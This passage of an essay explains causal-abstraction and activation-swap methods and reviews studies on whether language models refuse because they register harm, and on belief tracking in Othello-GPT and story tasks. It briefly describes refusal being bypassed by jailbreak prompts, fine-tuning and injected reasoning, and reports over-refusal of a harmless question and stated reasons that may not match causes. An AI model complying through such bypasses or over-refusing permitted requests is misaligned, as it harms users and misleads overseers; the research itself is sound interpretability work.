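The network is also a causal model, with its activations as the variables. The simplest intervention on either model fixes a variable at some value, overriding the rule that would normally set it.

Let *H* be the high-level model, which here is the two-step sum, and let *L* be the low-level one, the network. Run(*L*, *i*) stands for all the values that *L* ends up with when we run it under the intervention *i*. We also need two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the sum, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the sum. *H* is then an abstraction of *L* if

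τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we should get the same answer as if we had made the matching change to the sum.

Researchers usually check this with an **interchange intervention**, which copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. Suppose the network correctly answers 6 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 21 for (5, 7, 9), and certain activations in a middle layer are thought to hold *S*.

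1. Run the network on (5, 7, 9) and save those activations. If the claim is right, they stand for 5 + 7 = 12.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the same activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the network carry on as usual.

The claim predicts an answer of 12 + 3 = 15, which is the right answer to neither input. Other answers would suggest that the activations hold something else:

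| What the swapped activations hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The first number plus the second | 15 |
| The second number plus the third | 17 |
| The first number only | 10 |
| The total | 21 |
| Nothing that the network goes on to use | 6 |

An answer of 6 is the most instructive mismatch, because a probe might still read 12 from the saved activations even though the network did not use that information. An answer like 14.3 would be harder to interpret, since the activations might hold a mixture of things or the swap might have disrupted the network. None of these mismatches would show that the network never adds the first two numbers, because it might add them somewhere else.

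One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer. They call this rate the interchange intervention accuracy.

Even if the score is perfect, the activations might hold the first two numbers separately, without having added them. The swap would then bring in 5 and 7, and the network would still answer 5 + 7 + 3 = 15. To check whether the numbers have been added, researchers could swap smaller groups of activations. If one group gives 10 and another gives 11, the two numbers were still separate, and the translation τ added them. Similarly, a "harm state" might consist of separate signs that a request mentions staff, passwords and a false sender, which the network has not yet combined.

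The method can also test a chain of reasons, such as the one that leads from deceiving the staff to harming them to refusing. During the phishing request, we replace the deception state with one from a request for a soup recipe. If the chain is right, the harm state should change and the model should comply. We then repeat the replacement but restore the harm state to its phishing value. The model should now refuse. If it complies anyway, deception affects the refusal by a route that doesn't pass through harm.

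### From matching to meaning

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define when a brain or network carries out a particular computation. One of their examples is a task for children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures, such as two identical diamonds and two identical smiley faces, and must judge whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

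In a small hand-built network, two units compare the shapes. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are numbers that stand for the shapes, one unit computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and the other max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are zero if the shapes match, and exactly one is above zero if they don't. Researchers who trained a network on the task found no groups of units that played the roles of the algorithm's variables. But the algorithm fit when they rotated the axes, so that each variable corresponded to certain directions in the space of activations rather than to certain units.

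Geiger and colleagues therefore propose that a system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe the system's variables and group the new ones to get a causal abstraction. They add that an inner state can get its content from its role in the algorithm. For example, if the inputs already stand for faces and the output for "yes" or "no", then a state that serves as the second comparison represents that the faces match.

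It's harder to see how such a state could be wrong. Suppose the network treats one mismatched pair of faces as a match and gives the wrong answer. A slightly different algorithm, with an exception for that pair, fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network didn't misrepresent the faces. To say that it did, we have to prefer an algorithm that fits a little less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer it because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. Saying that a model "misjudged the password reminder" therefore relies on a standard that the swaps alone don't supply. Dretske looked for that standard in the state's history, specifically in what learning had recruited the state to indicate.

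### States the network never reaches

An interchange intervention has an advantage over setting activations to zero or to some large number, because the inserted values come from a real run. But the combination of those values with the network's other activations may never occur in a real run. In a network that adds three numbers, a first sum of 12 can occur with a third number of 3, because the input (5, 7, 3) produces both. A language model, however, may never have been in a state that combines "harmless" with every other sign of a phishing email. If it complies after the intervention, the reason may be that we removed the judgement of harm, or that we put the model into a state its training didn't prepare it for.

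Swaps along a single direction can mislead in a further way. If **h** is the list of activations in the current run and **s** is the list from the other run, the swap replaces **h** with

**h** + ((**s** − **h**)·**d**)**d**,

which changes the value along **d** and leaves the rest alone. Imagine a layer with two units. The first is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is 0 for every request that anyone sends, although the model would refuse if it ever rose above 0.5. The model's ordinary refusals come from somewhere else entirely.

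Now take **d** = (0.6, 0.8) and swap the value along **d** from a harmful request, (2, 0), into a harmless one, (0, 0). The difference along **d** is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the new activations are 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96). The second unit is now above 0.5, so the model refuses. This happens because **d** combines a unit that tracks harm but doesn't affect refusals with a unit that can cause refusals but is normally inactive. We could mistake the result for evidence that **d** is a harm direction that causes refusals. Two checks would expose the mistake. The second unit never reaches 0.96 in ordinary use, and swapping both units in full gives (2, 0), which doesn't produce a refusal. Makelov and colleagues have warned of "interpretability illusions" in experiments that swap part of a network's activations, though other researchers dispute some of their arguments.

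Steering, which means adding a large multiple of a direction, calls for the same caution. A doctor can make your leg kick by tapping your knee, but that isn't how you kick a ball. Joshi and colleagues say that steering can show that a direction controls a behaviour, but that it takes more evidence to show that the model itself uses that direction. This evidence might be that the direction works on new kinds of prompts, or that it combines with other interventions as the explanation predicts.

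### Several explanations, one score

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a perfect score identifies a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and say yes if you find either.

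The network was small enough for the researchers to try every group of units. Both of the candidate algorithms they tested matched the network perfectly, each in several places. They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then asking what each part computed. Many parts could do the task, and a single part often had several consistent interpretations.

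A language model has far more places than a network with six hidden units where an algorithm might fit by accident, but it also receives far more varied inputs, which could rule out some of the candidates. How much any remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the rival explanations disagree about. If, on two accounts of a refusal, the model registered the harm and refused because of it, and the accounts differ only over which layer registered it, then "it refused because it judged the request harmful" holds on both. If one account explains the refusal by harm and the other by policy, the developer needs to test requests that are harmful but permitted, or harmless but prohibited. Méloux and colleagues mention the option of accepting any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, but the harm and policy explanations would predict different behaviour once the policy changed.

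### When the translation does the work

With more radical redescriptions than rotating the axes, we can find steps that aren't there. Geiger and colleagues imagine a circuit for the matching task that compares the shapes but doesn't use the result. It computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, without comparing the faces separately. We can still recover that comparison, because the faces match exactly when the result for the shapes agrees with the final answer. After a suitable redescription, the circuit therefore implements the three-step algorithm. But to "change its comparison of the shapes", an experimenter has to replace the rule by which it computes the final answer.

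Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is very general. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions *any* algorithm for a task fits *any* network that does the task. The assumptions are that the network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that no two inputs produce the same activations.

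Under that last assumption, every input produces distinct activations, so an unlimited translation can identify the input from them, look up what the algorithm would have computed for it, and choose new activations that lead to the required output. This is rather like Block's machine, except that the lookup table is in the researcher's translation and not in the system under study.

Sutter and colleagues then tried this on language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. They used sentences like the one that GPT-2 Small completed, in which John gives a bottle of milk to Mary. The algorithm had one inner variable, for the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible translation, it matched untrained models in 100% of swaps, although their weights were still random and they couldn't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that can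 do the task.

A simpler translation that only rotated the axes came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had finished training, and its score rose roughly as the model got better at the task. That seems to favour simple translations, although Sutter and colleagues admit they can't turn this impression into a principled argument. Some networks may also encode information in more complicated ways that a rotation would miss. The dilemma in their title is that we may overlook real structure if we strictly limit the translations, but can find any structure we like if we don't.

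The best answer to this problem may be a further experiment in the same paper, in which the flexible translation did badly on names that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. It had apparently memorised facts about particular names rather than found anything that the network does with names in general.

Geiger and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the translation is bizarre, but they say that this doesn't always explain much. We usually want an explanation to also cover behaviour we haven't yet seen. For example, if a child succeeds with shapes and faces because she compares each pair, she should also succeed with arrows that point up and down. They cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used only simple translations and found that locating a model's inner variables helped predict how it would handle new versions of a task.

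For a refusal, the developer could fit the translation on English requests about phishing and then keep it fixed. If it still predicts the results of swaps for requests about explosives, or requests in Portuguese or in verse, the model probably has an internal state that tracks harm. If it has to be refitted for each topic, the developer may be supplying the judgement instead. The developer should also run the whole procedure on a network with random weights, which has no judgements to find.

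### Which cause was it this time?

Suppose that a developer has found a good candidate for the harm state. Inserting it while the model processes a request for a soup recipe makes the model refuse, so the state is *sufficient* for a refusal in that setting. It may not be *necessary*, because the model might refuse a phishing email without it, for example because of the policy. To test for necessity, the developer has to remove the state while the model processes a request that it would normally refuse. Joshi and colleagues criticise researchers who find that changing one part of a network affects its behaviour and then call that part "the" mechanism.

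Neither test settles which cause produced a particular refusal. In the case of the two competing processes, the one that responds to harm shuts off the one that responds to policy. Give each process the value 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't. During a phishing request, the experiments would turn out like this:

| What the experimenter does | Harm process | Policy process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
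| Nothing | 1 | 0 | Refusal |
| Removes the harm process | 0 | 1 | Refusal |
| Holds the policy process at 0 | 1 | 0 | Refusal |
| Removes the harm process and holds the policy process at 0 | 0 | 0 | Compliance |

The harm process caused this refusal, even though it wasn't necessary, because the policy process takes over when it is gone. If we hold the policy process at its actual value of 0 and remove the harm process, the refusal disappears. Removing the policy process while holding the harm process at its actual value of 1 changes nothing. These results would be reversed in a network where the policy process shuts off the harm process, even if the two networks responded identically to every prompt.

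One weakness of the experiment is that both processes are silent in the last row, which would never happen during a phishing request without the researchers' interference. We have to assume that the rest of the network responds to this state in its usual way. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by checking that the model still writes sensible text and refuses other harmful requests once they stop interfering.

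Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a network's insides into three kinds, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use refusal as their example:

- *Observation* supports claims about what goes with what. If activations at some layer differ between the prompts that a model refuses and those that it answers, we can say that refusal is readable from that layer.
- *Intervention* supports claims about what a change does. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, we can say that it has this effect on prompts like the ones we tested. We can't yet say that it would work against a new trick for getting round the model's refusals.
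- *Counterfactual* claims are about one occasion. Given that the model helped with this phishing email, what change to its activations would have made it refuse?

Researchers examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of verbs like "encodes". They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary, not bad experiments. Sorting claims by their verbs is bound to be imprecise.

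They also think that claims about a single occasion are very hard to establish, because we have to know what else to hold fixed. That is plainly true for a patient who recovered after taking a drug, since we can't go back and withhold it. Such claims are easier to establish for a network. If we save the input, the weights and the random numbers used to pick each token, we can repeat the run exactly and change only the activations we care about. This leaves little doubt about what the model would have written with different activations.

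The doubt returns when we describe the change in psychological words, because "if it hadn't judged the request harmful" could describe many situations, whereas "if these activations had been zero" describes only one. For example, a model with the crude backup rule about passwords would comply with a request for a soup recipe but refuse an honest request for a password reminder. Joshi and colleagues are right that someone has to say which situation they mean, and that facts about the network don't settle the choice.

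How much of this work a developer needs to do depends on which demand they make of "it refused because it judged the request harmful":

| Demand | Evidence that would support the explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only view | The model refuses harmful requests and helps with similar harmless ones, across new topics, wordings and languages | It writes the same email when the user asks in verse |
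| Some-realiser demand | Tracing this run shows that something amounting to the judgement, in whatever form, produced the refusal | A separate filter or the policy process produced it |
| Distinct-state demand | One state tracks harm on new kinds of request, and changing it changes refusals while leaving other abilities intact | A probe can read harm, but changing what it reads has no effect |
| Matching-structure demand | Swaps at every step give the predicted results, with a simple translation that the researchers fixed before testing it on new requests | The steps affect the refusal by the wrong route, or the same method fits a random network equally well |

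## Do models refuse because they judge a request harmful?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended heavily on a single direction in the activations. This direction is usually found by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Because chat models refuse most of the harmful requests and answer most of the harmless ones, the direction might represent that the request is harmful, or only that the reply will be a refusal. Some later researchers assumed that it represents harm.

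A direction that every refusal depends on could be a cause of refusing without being a reason for it. It could be like the wire behind a button that a night guard presses to close a gate. If somebody cuts the wire, the gate stays open, whether the guard wanted to keep out a burglar or just wanted to go home. The signal in the wire causes the gate to close in either case, but we can't learn from it why he pressed the button.

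Models also refuse when they don't know the answer, so we can check whether those refusals resemble harm-based refusals inside the network. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt might ask for the phone number of somebody who doesn't exist, and another for a real person's private number. The other two are similar questions that a model should answer. For each kind of refusal, they measured how the average activations differed between the refused prompts and their answerable partners.

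The two differences pointed in similar directions. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the layers where they were most similar. At a cosine of 0.75, two directions of length one each have a component of 0.94 along the line midway between them and 0.35 at right angles to it, so the two kinds of refusal share most of the change. Asking for the number of a person who doesn't exist harms nobody, so the shared part probably isn't a judgement of harm.

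### Requests that models get wrong

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer the harmless question "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?"

They studied small versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and recorded the activations at two points. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some markers that close the user's turn. At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, which gives a centre **r**, and for harmless requests that it answered, which gives a centre **a**. For a mistake with activations **h**, they then calculated

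*s* = cos(**h**, **r**) − cos(**h**, **a**),

which is positive if the mistake looks more like a harmful request that the model refused.

At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to **r**, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to **a**. At the end of the prompt, these mistakes grouped instead by whether the model answered or refused.

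On average, Llama 3's activations grouped requests like the one about leaving a job with the harmless ones. Something else, such as the violent word "sever", therefore probably set off the refusal, and "it misjudged the request" is probably the wrong description. Zhao and colleagues also tested prompts written to get round a model's refusals. For some kinds, the harm score often stayed high while the refusal score fell, so the model seems to have complied despite registering the harm. Prompts that relied on persuasion sometimes lowered the harm score too.

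These are only correlations. To test for causes, Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the end of the request as a harmfulness direction, and made a refusal direction in the same way at the end of the prompt. They added each one to the activations for harmless requests that the model normally answers. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the most effective layer produced refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction produced them 100% of the time. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. They suggest that a signal of harm may not always be enough for a refusal.

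### When "no" means harmless

The 94% figure doesn't show that the first direction has anything to do with harm. That direction could be a second way of triggering refusal. The two directions have a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but two quite different directions can both trigger refusal.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which taking a request to be harmful should make the model say yes. After a request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Three guesses about what an added direction does now lead to different predictions for a harmless request:

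| What the direction might do | Reply to the request itself | Reply to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model take the request to be harmful | Refusal | "Certainly" |
| Push the model towards refusing | Refusal | "No" |
| Push the model towards agreeing | Help | "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". These results match the predictions in the first and second rows, respectively. When the request really was harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

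This is the best evidence in the paper, because the harmfulness direction led to a refusal in one task and to "Certainly" in the other. A change in whether the model takes the request to be harmful would produce both replies, whereas a push towards refusing or towards agreeing would produce only one.

This evidence isn't conclusive, though. Zhao and colleagues' main results for the question about harm came from Qwen2, where the harmfulness direction was much less effective at producing ordinary refusals, although they report similar results for Llama 3. They also had to apply the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the question, because it did little otherwise, but they applied the harmfulness direction only to the text before the question. And "Certainly" meant "harmful" in every version of the question they list. Swapping the meanings of the two answers would test whether the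 effect swaps too.

A later attempt to repeat the result had mixed success. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a single-author preprint, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added a harm direction in two newer models. This reversed 33% of the replies from Qwen2.5 14B and, at first, 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. But a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a model's answers, so the Llama experiment needed a comparison with random directions at matched strength. In that comparison, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe". Zhao and colleagues used a different but closely related model, and their 94% would be easier to interpret with the same control.

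### Harmful or wrong?

A model that refuses to help somebody embezzle money might be responding only to signs of danger, or also to the fact that embezzling betrays an employer's trust. Reblitz-Richardson tried to find out how much of what a model can tell about right and wrong affects its refusals. The experiment on OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, went like this:

1. Compare the model's activations for morally loaded and neutral sentences, and extract a series of directions that capture the difference.
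2. Take pairs of similar requests, such as one for help with embezzling and one for help with keeping honest accounts, and swap activations between them.
3. Measure how far the swap changes the model's later activations along two directions, one for refusing and one for approving or disapproving of something.
4. Repeat the swap along only the first *k* moral directions, and divide its effect by the effect of the full swap.

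With 42 pairs of requests, the shares were:

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Swapping more moral content had a greater effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Swapping along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on harm, not on the broader moral content the model uses in moral judgement.

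The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. If harm accounts for a third of the effect and the moral directions for a quarter, with some overlap, something else caused most of the change in OLMo's refusal signal. Even the contrast between refusal and judgement could be partly chance, since the gap in a related comparison was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. The experiment also measured a signal inside the network instead of actual refusals. On a separate set of requests graded by severity, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe ones.

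The other three models gave different answers:

| Model | What refusals seem to depend on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Harm, with little of the broader moral content | Causal: swaps on 42 pairs, the study's main test |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad moral content | Causal: swaps, intended as a check on the main test |
| Qwen2.5 7B | More than the harm direction, but unclear how much more | Causal but inconclusive: swaps on 19 pairs |
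| GPT-OSS 20B | Harm | Correlational |

In Llama, swaps along the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while swaps along the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. An intervention that reduced Llama's refusals also lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, which didn't happen with OLMo. Llama's refusals may therefore involve something closer to a moral judgement.

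In GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral content. Another measurement gave 0.98 with harm, but Reblitz-Richardson discounts it because the two directions were computed from overlapping examples, so they were bound to be almost the same.

### More than one way to refuse

Refusal also seems to involve more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on what models write, instead of by comparing average activations. They found entire "cones" of directions that control refusal. If **b**₁ and **b**₂ are two such directions, the cone contains every mixture

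λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are not negative (or both zero),

and larger cones have more of these basic directions.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because changing one in an early layer may change the other in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected by interventions on the others. They found several, and concluded that distinct mechanisms drive refusal. However, they selected directions by how strongly they could change the output. Some of these directions may therefore control refusal when researchers intervene on them, but play little part in the refusals that users normally see.

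*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect. The proposed explanation is a shared core plus features that shape the style of the refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) says it is still unclear how many directions are needed to control refusal.

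Some results don't fit the idea that a single switch controls refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction in GPT-OSS whose removal stopped more than 4% of refusals while leaving the text coherent. Removing a simple switch should only make refusals rarer, but in OLMo, one intervention on the refusal direction changed the model's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, 33 of them from helping to refusing.

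The number of mechanisms that can make a model refuse doesn't settle what its reasons are. A model could have one reason that acts through several mechanisms, or many reasons that all act through the same one. But if several mechanisms can each produce a refusal independently, the fact that a model registered a request as harmful is weaker evidence that it refused for that reason.

### Back to the phishing email

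On the behaviour-only view, "it refused because it judged the request harmful" is a fair description of many ordinary refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused 96% of a standard set of harmful requests, and it normally answers harmless ones. If a model refuses to write the phishing email in any wording but helps with similar harmless emails, the explanation is true on this view. The explanation doesn't fit the refusal to discuss leaving a job, which depends on an alarming word. It also fits OLMo poorly on the graded requests, since the model helped with most of the worst ones.

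The some-realiser demand is met only if something that amounts to the judgement produced this refusal. That is plausible when Llama 3 refuses a plainly harmful request, because a harm signal is usually present and adding one to a harmless request usually leads to a refusal. But only tracing the particular run would rule out another cause. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the models began to comply although their harm scores hardly changed. In the terms of program explanation, taking a request to be harmful therefore programs for refusal only while the later steps work as usual.

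The evidence partly supports the requirement for a distinct state. The models have an internal signal for harm that is separate from the signal for refusal, but it may consist of several related signals. Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction for each of several kinds of request. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other harmfulness directions, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. When they subtracted this harmfulness direction while asking the model whether a request was harmful, the model answered "No" for every hateful or violent request. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning produced a "No" for only 32% of those requests.

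They also tested the harm score as a detector of harmful text. On a dataset used to test content moderation, the Qwen2 version caught 20% to 51% of the harmful text, depending on the category. After they added a few examples from the relevant category, it caught 83% to 95%. Most of these texts weren't requests, so the first result may understate how well the detector works on requests. Still, a signal that researchers must refit for each category is weaker evidence that the model has a single state for harm.

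The signals at least come in the order the matching-structure demand requires, with harm at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues leave how one affects the other for future work. In OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal to many attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. The strongest head supplied 12% of the signal attributed to heads, it took 67 heads to reach 80%, and none of the top ten simply passed on the harm signal. These experiments also didn't test the longer chain from deception to harm to refusal.

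In several cases, we should therefore replace "it judged the request harmful" with a narrower explanation. If an alarming word triggered the refusal, we should say that the wording caused it. If we know only that the refusal direction was active, we should say only that the network was in a state that leads to refusals. For OLMo, "it picked up signs of harm, among other things" is safer than "it saw that the request was wrong". If the harm signal turns out to differ between topics, "it took the request to be violent" may be more accurate than "it took the request to be harmful".

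### The reason the model gives

The phishing email could harm people, as the model's reply stated, but that may not be why the model refused to write it.

Li and colleagues found that 92% of GPT-4o's refusals and 77% of Llama 3.1 8B's gave no reason. But Llama 3.1 8B's refusals still seemed to depend on broad moral content, so the lack of a stated reason is poor evidence that nothing like a reason produced the refusal.

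Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that models' explanations of their own outputs are never grounded in the process that produced those outputs. When you ask a model why it gave an answer, the network produces more text by the same method. It doesn't read a record of its weights or activations, so Sarkar thinks the explanation cannot reflect them, even in theory. He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain.

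This goes too far, because the same signal could cause both a refusal and the reason the model gives for it. When a model writes "this could harm people" after "I can't help", attention gives the network access to information it computed from the request, which may include the harm signal that led to the refusal. The model's explanation could be correct without describing its activations, just as you can truthfully say you took an umbrella because of the rain without knowing anything about your neurons. Sarkar notes that people's explanations of their behaviour rarely mention such mechanisms. But he is right that a model could also produce the sentence without using that signal.

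Experiments by Son and colleagues suggest how a model's stated reason for refusing might differ from what caused the refusal. They describe refusal as "commit-then-specify". The network first commits to refusing, through a mechanism shared by different kinds of refusal, and later layers then specify whether the grounds are ignorance or safety. If so, the reason might be chosen to fit a refusal the network has already committed to.

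But these measurements don't show that the grounds for refusing come too late to matter. They were taken at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so "later" means deeper in the network, not after the refusal. Something must also have triggered the shared mechanism, possibly the harm in one case and the missing person in the other. Some differences between the two kinds of refusal were visible from the early layers. A probe trained on safety refusals correctly classified about 80–86% of the prompts about missing knowledge, while a probe trained on missing-knowledge refusals correctly classified only about 58–63% of the safety prompts.

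*Refuse without Refusal* reports that models trained on only the rationale for a refusal, without the statement that declines, were more willing to help with harmless requests that look harmful. A rationale has to mention something about the request, while "I can't help with that" fits any refusal, so training on rationales might teach a model to respond to what makes a request harmful. The stated reason would then be more likely to be the real one, but the result only shows which requests the models answer, not why they refuse.

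A model's stated reason for refusing can be true of the request without explaining the refusal. Suppose OLMo refuses to help somebody embezzle money and says that it would betray the employer's trust. Embezzling does betray the employer's trust, and OLMo may well use information about trust when asked for a moral judgement. But if Reblitz-Richardson's results hold up, its refusals depend very little on that kind of information. The betrayal of trust would then be a good reason to refuse, and perhaps one OLMo had, but not the reason it refused.

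Zhao and colleagues' results support this separation. The refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, but it generally didn't make the model say that they were harmful. What a model says about harm and whether it refuses can therefore have different causes. Researchers could test the phishing refusal directly by replacing its harm signal with one from a harmless request. If the model then helps, harm was probably the reason it had refused. If it still refuses but now cites its provider's policy, the harm signal was affecting the explanation but not the decision. If it still refuses and still says that the email could harm people, the stated reason probably also depended on something else.

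Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so researchers can test whether that thinking affects refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. When they held the written reasoning constant, the outcome varied much less, so the reasoning does affect whether the model refuses. In models trained to imitate a larger one, though, small differences in the opening sentence could completely determine the decision, before most of the reasoning had been written.

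Reblitz-Richardson wrote reasoning for GPT-OSS that presented seven harmless requests as harmful, and the model refused all seven. When the supplied reasoning instead defended ten harmful requests, the model complied with six, and with five in a second run. So GPT-OSS can refuse because of an argument about harm, at least when somebody else supplies it. To find out whether it refuses because of its own argument, researchers would have to change only the sentence in which the model gives its reason. That change may make no difference if the opening sentence of the reasoning has already determined whether the model refuses.

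## Do inner states that encode beliefs and concepts guide behaviour?

An early and well-known experiment on whether a network uses its inner states involved the board game Othello. It is much easier to say what a model should keep track of in a board game, where a player needs to know which pieces are on which squares, than in judging a request harmful, where nobody can say exactly.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves, such as "F5, D6, C3". They gave it neither the rules nor a description of the board. It learned to continue a game with legal moves, which is hard to do from a list because a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. The researchers then trained probes that could usually predict from the network's activations whether a square was empty, black or white.

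The probes alone didn't show that the network used this information. To test whether it did, the researchers changed the activations until the probe classified a disc as white instead of black, then let the network continue. The network now favoured moves that would have been legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that can't arise in a legal game, so the network can't simply have been recalling a similar game from its training. The experiment therefore supported a causal reading of explanations such as "It suggested that move because it took the disc to be white."

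In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes work if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". If such a network relies on a "bag of heuristics", altering its representation of one disc may change the output through dozens of local rules rather than through anything like a map. In that case, an explanation that mentions only that disc could still be correct, but "it consulted its map of the board" would be false.

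Othello-GPT also uses its representation of the board only to pick legal moves. We can't ask it who is winning, so we can't find out whether the same representation would guide anything else.

### Who thinks it's coffee?

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B short stories about two people and asked what each person believed. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The right answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what Bob believes the cup contains. The model got 95.7% of such questions right, and the researchers studied only the ones it got right.

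They propose that the model finds the answer like this:

1. As it reads, it marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the coffee.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their marks reach the end of the prompt. Attention finds the place in the story with the same two marks and fetches the drink's mark, "second".
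4. Attention uses this mark to find the second drink and fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call the last two steps *lookbacks*, because the model goes back for a piece of information only once it needs it.

Their best test of this algorithm uses a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the activations at the end of this story's prompt into the run on the original story. The model should answer "tea" if the copied activations hold the word "tea", and "beer" if they hold the mark "first", because beer is the first drink in the original story. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer" almost every time, and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea". It is hard to think of another simple explanation for "beer", since it is not the correct answer to either prompt. Of the 8,192 dimensions in each list of activations, 20 were enough to carry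 the mark and 33 to carry the word.

In other stories, the text says that Bob can see what Carla does, so he should know about the coffee too. The researchers think a third lookback brings in what Carla did, but they couldn't establish exactly what information it fetches. Parts of the analysis also held for a larger model and another set of stories. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* that models' representations of belief are brittle when the prompt changes, which is a reason not to expect the same results everywhere. However, they could correct some wrong answers by editing the activations.

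For these stories, the explanation "it answered 'coffee' because it worked out what Carla put in the cup" comes close to meeting the matching-structure demand. The explanation doesn't mention Carla's beliefs because, when the characters can't see each other, what she believes is in her cup is just what she put in it, so a model could answer correctly by tracking who put what in each cup. The stories in which Bob watches Carla are a better test of whether the model tracks beliefs, but the researchers are least sure of the mechanism in those stories.

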